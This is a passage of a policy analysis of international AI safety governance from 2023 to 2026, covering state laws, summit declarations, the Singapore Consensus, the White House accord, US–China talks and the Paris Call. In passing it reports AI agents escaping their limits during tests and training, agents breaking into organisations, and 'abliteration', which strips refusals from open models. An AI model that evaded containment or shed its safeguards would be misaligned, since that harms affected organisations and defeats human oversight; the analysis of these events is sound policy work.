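The laws go further than Seoul in some respects. Companies must report serious incidents to the authorities, within 24 hours in California if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and within 72 hours in New York. SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk, which the governments at Bletchley never did. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits.

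These approaching legal deadlines seem to have improved the documents. The Future of Life Institute reports that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines neared. The dates it gives fit this best for Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which all issued new versions in March or April 2026, while the versions from OpenAI and xAI date from 2025. As with the cluster before Paris, the dates are better evidence of when companies wrote things down than of how they behave.

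A law that makes companies follow their own frameworks can also give them a reason to promise less. If a company could be fined for breaking a pause pledge, a cautious lawyer might advise removing the pledge. Anthropic dropped its pledge eight weeks after California's SB 53 took effect, though it did not give the law as a reason. Anthropic also has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, dated March 2026, which uses the lower legal threshold for catastrophe and mainly covers models it offers to outsiders. Having two documents lets a company separate what regulators can enforce from what it only intends to do. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation of SB 53.

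It is unclear whether the people who drafted these laws got their ideas from Seoul. Zhang and colleagues say that company frameworks informed the rules in the EU, California and New York, and GovAI calls the frameworks a foundation for all three. This is evidence that the companies influenced the rules, but neither source quotes a drafter who cites the summit. The similar wording doesn't show much about the summit's influence either, because the Seoul commitments and the laws could both be based on the company frameworks of 2023. GovAI's claim also fits the EU's code better than the AI Act itself, because negotiators settled the Act's main terms in December 2023, three months after the first framework appeared.

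Seoul probably contributed to the laws indirectly. A legislator who wants to require safety frameworks has a stronger case when twelve companies already have one than when only three do, because the industry can't easily call the requirement impractical. Holden Karnofsky, an AI policy researcher, argued in 2024 that voluntary frameworks could serve as prototypes for regulation. If the Paris deadline led several more companies to adopt frameworks, it made the laws somewhat easier to pass. This is an inference, and a record of how legislators in Sacramento, Albany and Brussels used the Seoul text would be better evidence.

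### What would settle the question

A convincing test would compare companies that signed in Seoul with similar companies that did not. The obvious comparisons are DeepSeek and Alibaba, which did not sign and have published no framework. But if signing made no difference and 12 of these 22 companies published for other reasons, there would still be about a one in five chance that neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba did. Both are also Chinese, and none of the three Chinese signatories published a framework either, so conditions in China may explain the result better than not signing.

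With so few companies, internal records would be better evidence than statistics. Emails and plans from before May 2024 could show whether Meta or Amazon had already decided to write a framework, and budgets could show whether either company later hired more people to test models. Researchers would also have to measure something closer to safety than whether a company published a framework, such as how well it protects its model weights, or how often testers get past the safeguards on models released before and after the pledge.

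The best evidence that the pause pledge works would be a company holding back a model because it had promised to, after tests showed that the model had crossed a threshold and while competitors carried on. No company has yet documented such a case. OpenAI's August pause comes closest, but it can't be attributed to the promise alone because of the Hugging Face attack.

Future hosts could make these questions easier to answer. Before companies sign anything in Geneva, the Swiss government could ask each of them to state in writing what it already plans to do, then publish the answers a year later. This would cost almost nothing and make it harder for companies to present existing plans as the result of a summit.

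## Did the wider agenda push safety out?

At the later summits, governments took up more subjects and promised less about severe risk. But at the Seoul summit, governments widened the agenda and still produced the most detailed text on severe risk in the series. This is the best reason to doubt the common criticism that adding subjects led governments to promise less.

### The declarations side by side

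Governments endorsed one main text at each of the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi summits. In Seoul, leaders agreed a declaration with an annex, and ministers agreed a longer statement the next day. The table below uses the English versions from the UK government (Bletchley), the Australian Department of Industry (both Seoul texts, in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024), the Prime Minister of Canada (Paris) and the Embassy of India, Belgrade (*AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, 2026).

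Readers can repeat the comparison by searching each text for words beginning with "catastroph" or "severe", "control" or "oversight", "threshold", "test" or "evaluat", and "institute", and then for a year or a named future meeting. In the first five rows, a word counts only if the sentence concerns dangers from AI or work to prevent them. If the signatories refer to another document, its contents do not count.

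| Does the text mention … | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul leaders, 2024 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic or severe harm? | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Loss of control? | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Risk thresholds? | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Model testing? | Yes | Yes, in the annex | Yes | No | No |
| Safety institutes? | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
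| A follow-up date? | 2024 | The next summit, undated | Before the Paris summit | Other events in 2025 | No |

A more generous reader could change a few cells in the table. The Paris signatories listed "audit" among the things a new platform would support, and the New Delhi text includes "benchmarks" in its description of a shared set of tools. Either could count as testing. The leaders in Seoul and the signatories in Paris also noted the companies' voluntary commitments, which contain thresholds. The table also ignores emphasis, so it treats one clause the same as a full page.

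The choice between the Seoul texts matters more. Someone who reads only the leaders' declaration will conclude that governments were already losing interest in severe risk in May 2024. A reader of the ministers' statement would instead see continued interest that dropped abruptly nine months later.

The ministers wrote six numbered paragraphs on safety, four on innovation and three on inclusivity. France, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all endorsed the statement. An interest in development therefore did not stop these governments from discussing biological weapons and AI that evades human oversight. But firm wording may have been easier to agree on because China did not endorse the statement, or because Britain co-chaired the summit.

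Lack of space is a poor explanation for why the Paris and New Delhi texts left out severe risk. Both are shorter than the Bletchley Declaration, and the New Delhi text has a section on secure and trusted AI that could have included a sentence on it.

### Other explanations for the decline

If the change of government in Washington pushed safety out, safety should have disappeared only after Trump took office on 20 January 2025, and it should have survived in any text the United States refused to sign. The timing only just fits, given how early officials drafted the Paris statement. That statement left out severe risk even though the United States didn't sign it, so the second prediction fails unless the other governments had already cut the text to please the Americans, as Mowshowitz claims. The American explanation works better for New Delhi, because a host who wanted a signature from an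 administration opposed to global governance of AI had good reason to avoid the subject.

Competition between states gives governments a good reason to avoid binding promises, but it does not explain as well why they stopped mentioning the danger. Competition should make governments avoid anything that might slow their own companies, while they go on cooperating where they have little to lose. RUSI describes an international investment race in early 2025, when OpenAI announced its $500 billion Stargate project and the Bank of China proposed $137 billion for AI infrastructure. Governments also continued to cooperate on testing methods. But the rivalry was older than the summits. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and both countries still endorsed the Bletchley Declaration a year later.

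A third explanation is that hosts promote whatever they hope to gain from. This fits every summit reasonably well. Ritchie and colleagues recount that Sunak wanted Britain to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation". Britain had little chance of matching the United States or China in building models. France had Mistral to promote, and India wanted data centres. South Korea is a partial exception, since it had its own AI companies to promote but still co-hosted the summit that produced the strongest text. The explanation is also suspiciously easy to apply in hindsight, because almost any agenda can be made to look like the host's interest.

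In the Paris and New Delhi declarations, governments neither mentioned the institutes nor gave them the unfinished task of setting thresholds. They would probably have done both if they had deliberately handed the work over. This suggests they had not, although some defenders think leaders no longer need to discuss these risks because the institutes now do the technical work.

The institutes also depend on politicians for access to models, whatever their technical skill. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining some frontier models. Britain's institute had resumed testing by 12 October 2026, when the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that its work included Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

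The hosts' priorities and the change in Washington therefore explain more of safety's decline than the number of topics does. The wider agenda probably still made safety easier to drop. France could neglect frontier risk and still have a full programme, which Britain could not have done at a summit it had called to discuss that risk.

There have been only four summits, each with a different lead host, so nobody can separate these causes with much confidence. RUSI takes up a proposal from an Oxford report to split future summits into two tracks, one on governing frontier AI and the other on using AI in the public interest. This would provide a better test. If other topics had been crowding safety out, a separate track should revive it. If governments have lost interest in safety, they will send junior officials to that track and agree on nothing.

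### The Singapore Consensus and the side events

On 26 April 2025, about ten weeks after the Paris summit, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue et al., 2025) describes the process. A committee of eight researchers, including Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and two professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing, wrote a draft based on the International AI Safety Report and on research agendas from companies, academics and government bodies. All participants received the draft, and the committee revised it over several rounds of comments.

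The contributors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and people from the British, French, Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean institutes. They took part as individuals, so the document does not bind their employers. The list includes nobody from the American government's institute.

Song and colleagues divide the research into three areas:

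- Risk assessment means finding out how likely and how severe a harm is. Researchers need measurements that others can repeat, and secure ways for outsiders to test a model without being able to steal it.
- Development means specifying how a system should behave, building it to do so, and verifying that it does.
- Control means monitoring a system once people are using it and intervening when something goes wrong.

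Song and colleagues' first example of something competitors might want to share is carefully defined risk thresholds. They compare such cooperation to Boeing and Airbus working together on aviation safety, where neither company gains much by withholding what it knows. So part of the work that ministers had planned in Seoul did move elsewhere, but it became a research question. Song and colleagues exclude policy research and do not try to settle which level of risk governments should forbid.

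Singapore organised a second meeting in May 2026, with contributors from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) added a fourth area, societal resilience, because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough. Resilience measures include patching critical software faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, including giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure that people can interrupt it.

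Tegmark argued that such research can create political will. He told AFP that scientists' warnings about nuclear winter had made Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev take the danger seriously without anyone having to live through one, according to The Star's *Researchers reboot push for AI safety after Paris summit bust*. His example supports research as a way to persuade leaders, but Reagan and Gorbachev still had to negotiate, and only they could commit their countries.

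Bengio and colleagues call their consensus "not a policy document", and they say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. In those cases, the developers didn't have enough reason to use what researchers already knew. Better research would not have given them one, but a legal duty or a condition on selling the model might have.

Safety researchers also continued to meet alongside the summits, as they had in Paris. Brookings reports that Bengio presented the second International AI Safety Report in New Delhi. Groups including AI Safety Connect and The Future Society joined discussions of safety and testing, where a recurring problem was that new models quickly make tests outdated. Brookings concludes that safety persisted as a practical matter of tests and standards. That is true of the people who attended these discussions, but the heads of government in the main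 hall were discussing something else. Only governments can give an institute legal access to models or order a company to delay a release, and neither Singapore nor the side events produced a promise to do so.

### Do summits give governments an excuse not to legislate?

This charge fits Britain better than any other country. Shortly before the Bletchley summit, Sunak said "the UK's answer is not to rush to regulate", and asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not fully understand. After the summit, Britain had a declaration, a new institute and voluntary testing agreements, but no law on frontier AI.

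But demand for a law grew in the eight months after the summit, which suggests that the summit did not work as a substitute for legislation. Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, responded to the Bletchley Declaration by calling for binding requirements on developers. In February 2024 Sunak's own government accepted that every country would eventually want some mandatory rules. Labour then won the July election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the "handful of companies" building the most powerful models.

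Labour then failed to produce the bill. Computer Weekly's opinion piece *The upcoming King’s Speech* complained in March 2026 that neither a draft expected by the end of 2024 nor a consultation due in late 2025 had appeared. On 13 May 2026 the King read out the government's plans for the new session of Parliament, which contained 37 bills, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026). One would let businesses test AI products under temporarily relaxed rules. IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* called the absence of an AI bill conspicuous, given the government's repeated commitments.

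In September, Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* found that nothing had changed under Andy Burnham, who had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, had introduced his own bill to prohibit superintelligence, with a second reading scheduled for 13 November. The bill had no government support, and bills from individual MPs rarely become law without it.

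In October, after AI agents had broken into several organisations, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The government planned to amend a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament so that authorities could learn of serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Even the duty to report incidents might apply only to operators of essential services that suffer an attack.

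The summit is a weak explanation for this delay. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers feared losing investment, especially from American companies that could easily go elsewhere. Kyle changed his tone once he was in government and dealing with companies that he said were "outspending our entire British state" on innovation. Davé (2026), in *AI Report Card Update!*, suspects a "Washington effect", in which American hostility to regulation discourages other governments from regulating. Either pressure would have held back a bill even if Bletchley had never happened.

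There is better evidence that voluntary testing has delayed the law. Narayan told Reuters in August 2026 that Britain would consider binding rules if its voluntary arrangements no longer protected the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. The minister was openly treating the agreements as an alternative to legislation, and leaders had discussed model testing with the companies at Bletchley. So a summit can contribute to delay by producing an arrangement that works well enough for ministers to defend.

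A government can endorse a summit declaration and still regulate AI. The European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023 and passed the AI Act the following March. But it had published its plans for regulating AI in 2020, so work on the Act was already well under way and a summit was unlikely to stop it. California and New York are weaker counterexamples than they seem, because neither state was a party to the summit declarations. Their legislators could not use an international agreement of their own as an excuse not to act.

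The US Congress may become a better test. In September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump, who has encouraged the industry to police itself. Two months later Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI before it, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws. The accord did not end the demand for legislation, but it could help Trump resist that demand. He has objected to anything that might hinder the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

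Britain has already had a chance to act on Narayan's condition. Voluntary arrangements did not prevent the break-ins of 2026, yet the government still proposed no duties for developers. Ministers may not see the break-ins as a failure of those arrangements. If they do, there must be another main reason for their reluctance, most likely fear of losing American investment and goodwill.

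## Do other venues do better?

If summits are a poor place to deal with severe risk, governments could work on it at the United Nations, in the G7, in direct talks between the United States and China, or by making agreements with their own companies. In November 2026 President Macron instead tried a short declaration by a few governments and companies. Some of these venues include countries the summits lack, and others move faster, but verification is weak in all of them.

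| Venue | Who takes part | What they have agreed on severe risk | Who checks | Results by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Up to about 90 states, and leading companies | Texts from Bletchley and Seoul; the Seoul commitments | No official body | Network of institutes, scientific report, 12 of 20 promised frameworks |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 member states | Its mandate is discussion | Nobody | One session |
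| Hiroshima reporting framework | G7 governments, the OECD and willing companies | A code covering weapons, cyberattacks and self-copying models | Companies report on themselves | Published company reports |
| White House accord | The US government and six companies | Internal controls | Outside auditors | No published audit |
| US–China talks | Two governments | A dialogue and an incident channel | Nobody | Leaders' talks; channel not working in mid-November |
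| Paris Call | Six to nine states, and nine or ten companies | Means of shutting models down; tests for misuse and loss of control | National authorities and independent evaluators, on terms still to be settled | A signed text |

### The United Nations

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and was open to all 193 member states, as Tanner and colleagues report. The next session is due in New York in May 2027, a month before the Geneva AI summit. Governments use the dialogue to compare their policies and discuss cooperation, but they can't set rules there or question a company about a particular model.

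The General Assembly created the dialogue in August 2025, together with an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and report every year on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, without recommending policies. Their report resembles the International AI Safety Report, but the panel has a broader subject and a stronger claim to speak to every country, because the General Assembly approved its members. Neither the panel nor the dialogue covers military uses of AI.

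The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The host of an AI summit needs consensus, but the Assembly could outvote the United States, so the panel was able to begin its work. However, the vote does not give scientists access to unreleased models in California.

The Security Council has more power because its decisions can bind every member state. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed it on AI's dangers in September, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). But the United States, which rejects international control of AI, can veto its decisions, and so can China.

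### The G7

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, the G7 governments published a code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI. They named it after Hiroshima, the site of that year's G7 summit. The code asks companies to look for severe risks, including models that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks and models that could copy themselves.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, added a reporting framework in February 2025. Companies answer standard questions about how they identify risks, test and secure their systems, and respond to incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

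The OECD's common reporting format is an improvement on Seoul, where companies promised one document by a set date but never agreed to report their progress in a common format. If a company answers the same questions repeatedly, outsiders can see when it drops a safeguard. But participation is voluntary and the OECD doesn't audit the answers, so a careless company can make its practices sound better than they are or choose not to report.

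The G7 also brings leaders and AI executives together. At a lunch during its summit in Évian on 17 June 2026, Altman called for an international forum that would set accepted testing standards and analyse risks impartially, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026), an Associated Press story. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, said afterwards, "I think the consensus was we need something."

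The lunch also showed why even allies struggle to agree on that something. Days earlier, the American order against Anthropic's Fable 5 had barred foreign nationals from using the company's newest models. Macron said it was good that American officials recognised the danger, but called their response "strictly nationalist". He urged the United States to share its best models with other democracies and promised more money for French AI in case it refused. A government that cannot count on access to a model has a reason to help build its own, which adds another competitor to the race.

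### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", as NDTV Profit reported.

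The accord's main advantage is that its members include most of the leading American developers and the government with the most power over them. That government had ordered a model withdrawn three months earlier, so the companies have reason to think it could act again if they ignored the accord.

The auditors could also fill a gap left by the Seoul commitments, under which companies judge their own compliance. How much they help will depend on what they check and whether they publish their findings. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own procedures can approve one with poor procedures. Financial auditors work to common accounting standards and face legal consequences for serious failures, but AI auditors have no agreed standard for how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable.

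Other countries have no part in the accord, although their citizens would share the consequences of a failure. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord, but his administration also wants to win the AI race, so it might be reluctant to publish an audit that embarrasses an American company or slows one down.

### The United States and China

The talks between the United States and China involve the two states whose restraint would matter most. After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting due by November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", and that it was unclear what would count as an incident or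 what each side would have to tell the other.

Governments need a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Suppose an American company's AI agents escape from a test and break into a Chinese bank. Officials in Beijing would see an intrusion from American computers and could mistake it for a state attack. A quick warning could stop them from retaliating and help the bank limit the damage. Such an incident is plausible, since OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July.

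In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two governments would use talks around a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other about safety problems. They would also discuss sharing ways of testing advanced systems (VOA 2026, citing Reuters). Reuters' sources said that the incident channel was not yet operational and that the governments had mostly relied on direct contact between senior officials.

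Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. VOA reported that Bessent later told CNBC the two had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. Neither government included this in a written statement, so the public has only an American official's summary of what Xi accepted. "Involved" could mean anything from approving each strike to switching on a system that then chooses its own targets.

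An earlier agreement was narrower but firmer. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House recorded this in its written account of their meeting. If Bessent is right, the new understanding covers many more decisions, but it will be harder to hold either side to it.

VOA's report on the Shenzhen understanding does not mention the incident channel, so the latest evidence is still that the channel was not working in mid-November. A two-month delay is not excessive, since the United States and the Soviet Union took about ten weeks to open their hotline after agreeing to it in June 1963. But they had already decided what to install, whereas the American and Chinese governments apparently still had to decide when to use theirs.

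A working phone line also helps only if the other government answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes it very hard for them to take strong action together. The results so far fit her view. The two governments have talked about warnings, tests and military decisions, all of which are compatible with building more powerful models as fast as possible.

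### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 Macron gathered about 50 political leaders, executives, researchers and others, in person and by video, to discuss AI's security risks. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom took part, as did Bessent and representatives of the UN and the OECD, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Executives from seven companies also attended, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* notes that the European Union, which already has binding rules for the most capable models, had no official representative.

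The meeting ended with a declaration, which the Élysée published in *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies. The Dutch copy, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out one company, Sakana AI.

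The nine states on the Dutch list are the same nine whose leaders took part, so the Dutch may have confused participants with signatories. The three extra governments could also have signed overnight, since the text was open to new endorsements. But *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) still counted six states on the evening after the Dutch published their list. It is therefore unclear whether Britain signed.

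The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Only five of the ten companies on the Canadian list had signed the Seoul commitments: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Mistral had still not published the framework it promised in Seoul, so its signature is weak evidence that it will keep the new promises.

The signatories want to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models. It would focus on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control, subjects that the hosts in Paris and New Delhi had left out. They expect the network of AI safety institutes to help make test results comparable. They also plan a public store of test methods and of findings that are safe to release.

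The companies' promises differ from those they made in Seoul.

| Subject | Seoul commitments, 2024 | Paris Call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on risk | Each company sets its own thresholds | None |
| Stopping a model | Do not develop or deploy it if the risk stays above the threshold | Build the means to restrict, pause or shut it down |
| Disclosure | Publish a safety framework | Disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks |
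| Outside testing | Explain what part outsiders play, "if at all" | Support independent evaluation, "where appropriate" |
| Deadline | February 2025 | None |

The promise about shutdown is the most notable. It covers training and a company's internal use of its models, which matters because agents escaped their limits during tests and training in 2026, before any customer was involved. But the promise doesn't specify when to use the shutdown mechanisms, so a company could install excellent ones and keep running a dangerous model. The Seoul pause pledge at least tied stopping to a level of risk, although each company chose that level.

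The promise also covers only operations within the company's control, which excludes copies of open-weight models that other people run. The signatories acknowledge the related danger of "abliteration", altering an open model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, but they promise nothing specific about it.

The most firmly worded promise is "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Its effect depends on whether a country has such standards, so it adds little in Britain, which has no law on frontier AI. The governments did not promise to pass one. They also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and outsiders could check country by country whether these exist.

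The rest is more tentative. Governments and companies recognise the value of sharing information about serious incidents, and will explore whether a new mechanism would help. Libnanews (2026) notes that the Élysée's communiqué gives no timetable for the promises and no sanctions for breaking them. The French and Dutch copies include "verification" in a list of urgent goals, but the Canadian copy omits the word from the same sentence.

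Critics of earlier efforts were divided. Bengio, who had called on leaders at the 2025 Paris summit to take the science more seriously, supported the declaration through his research organisation, LawZero. SaferAI, whose researchers had found weakened commitments in the companies' frameworks, also signed. But CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the text was too weak, Stanciuc reports. CeSIA helped launch the campaign for international red lines on AI by the end of 2026, and the declaration's signatories did not agree on any red lines.

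Both reactions are reasonable. Bengio could support the declaration because it names the risks that the Paris summit neglected. CeSIA could reject it because it doesn't set the shared limits on risk that governments left unfinished after Seoul.

The French presidency said the declaration was the first to bring together company commitments for a coordinated international response, according to ABC Color. That is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which the declaration cites as part of its groundwork. The signatories also credit the Hiroshima process, the Évian lunch and the Security Council meeting, but do not mention the 2025 Paris summit, which Macron hosted.

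### Whether agendas follow events

In February 2025 Macron's envoy, Anne Bouverot, justified leaving loss of control off the agenda by saying there was no evidence of it yet. Twenty-one months later Macron asked governments and companies to test for it. France still wanted to attract investment and Mistral was still its national champion, so neither can explain the change.

The more likely cause is the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into several organisations. Macron opened his announcement of the Paris Call by saying that AI's rapid advance had already shown "real risks for our collective security". Within about four months of the July attack, the Security Council, the White House, the Chinese and American presidents and Macron's group had all taken up AI safety. These venues have little in common, so a shared outside cause is more plausible than a sudden improvement in any one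 format.

The dispute over access to American models gave Macron another motive. If Europe can lose access to the most capable systems at short notice, France has an interest in common rules that make American officials more willing to share them. In a November interview, he said Europe would regulate frontier AI and push the Americans, Canadians and others to do the same, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026).

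Events don't always change an agenda, though. In August, after the break-in at Hugging Face had become public, the Swiss cabinet left frontier AI out of its priorities for the Geneva summit. A host who has spent months planning a broad event may find it hard to change the agenda, whereas Macron could choose a subject and invite only people willing to discuss it. The small format probably also allowed firmer wording on loss of control than 58 governments would have accepted.

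Macron's attention also soon turned from safety to competition. Six days after the Paris Call, he proposed raising about €50 billion over five years and building a gigawatt of computing capacity by the end of 2028 to keep Mistral at the frontier, according to ABC Color's *Macron apuesta por la francesa Mistral para competir con EEUU y China* (2026). On 2 December, he and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, presented a plan for joint AI projects by eight European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Siemens. "We are convinced that we can win this race," Macron said afterwards, according to enikos.gr's *Μακρόν και Γέτεν κινητοποιούν οκτώ βιομηχανικούς κολοσσούς* (2026).

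He may see no contradiction, since the declaration presents safety as a foundation for wider use of AI. But an agenda that changes with the news can change back, and the Paris Call has no deadline or staff to keep governments working on it if 2027 passes without another serious incident.

### Small groups and universal ones

A small group can act quickly and avoid the objections of governments outside it. It is most useful when its members control whatever they are trying to limit. The US–China talks meet this condition for frontier development better than any other venue. Neither country signed the Paris Call, so it does not meet the condition, and its supporters will have to rely on the companies that signed.

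The United States already leads a small group with real influence over AI hardware. In November, it and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and Britain, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, VOA reports. They plan to cooperate against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology. Governments that wanted to enforce a limit on AI training would need similar cooperation to track chips. But this group is cooperating for economic security, and VOA reports that China has objected to "closed, exclusive groupings" of this kind.

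Universal venues have a better claim to make rules for everyone. A government is more likely to accept a standard it helped to write than one written by rivals or former colonial powers. Reach also matters. Two governments might be able to restrain the largest training runs, but hospitals and power companies everywhere need warnings about AI-assisted cyberattacks, and a terrorist can download an open model in a country that has never attended a summit.

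A declaration's subject affects how many governments will sign it. On 10 November, the day after the Paris Call, dozens of countries signed a separate French declaration on protecting children from AI, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). No more than nine had signed the declaration on frontier risks. Protecting children is an easier promise for a politician to defend, and most governments can act on it without challenging the United States or China.

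Governments can also start with a small group and then widen it, as they did with nuclear weapons. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union gave a disarmament committee in Geneva identical drafts of a treaty to stop the spread of these weapons. Other governments then won stronger language on disarmament and on peaceful nuclear technology, and nearly every country eventually joined. For AI, an agreement between the United States and China on tests or incident reports could serve as the first draft, which other countries could then try to change through the UN. The two governments have not published such a draft.

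### Britain's G20 presidency

The G20 includes the United States, China, India and the European Union, but has far fewer members than the UN. Britain takes over its presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham told Macron's meeting that he intended to put AI at the forefront of the G20's discussions. Libnanews reports that he also offered the AI Security Institute's expertise and wants to advance international standards while promoting uses of AI such as treating cancer and dementia.

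The timing could suit Britain. The summit in Geneva in June will have no leaders' session, while G20 leaders normally meet every year. Officials could use the Geneva summit to work out a proposal on testing or incident reports and ask G20 leaders to approve it later.

In 2009, after the financial crisis, G20 leaders created the Financial Stability Board, whose members review one another's progress on financial rules. The board cannot fine a country, but it has staff and keeps working between summits. An AI equivalent could compare how governments test models and act as the secretariat that the AI summits lack.

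Britain would still need the United States to agree, or at least not object, because the G20 works by consensus. The United States boycotted the 2025 leaders' summit in Johannesburg, and the other members adopted a declaration without it. They could do the same for AI, but a standard for frontier models would then have the same weakness as the Paris Call, because the country that builds most of those models would not have agreed to it. Burnham also has to persuade other governments to accept firmer rules when his own has not passed any for frontier developers.
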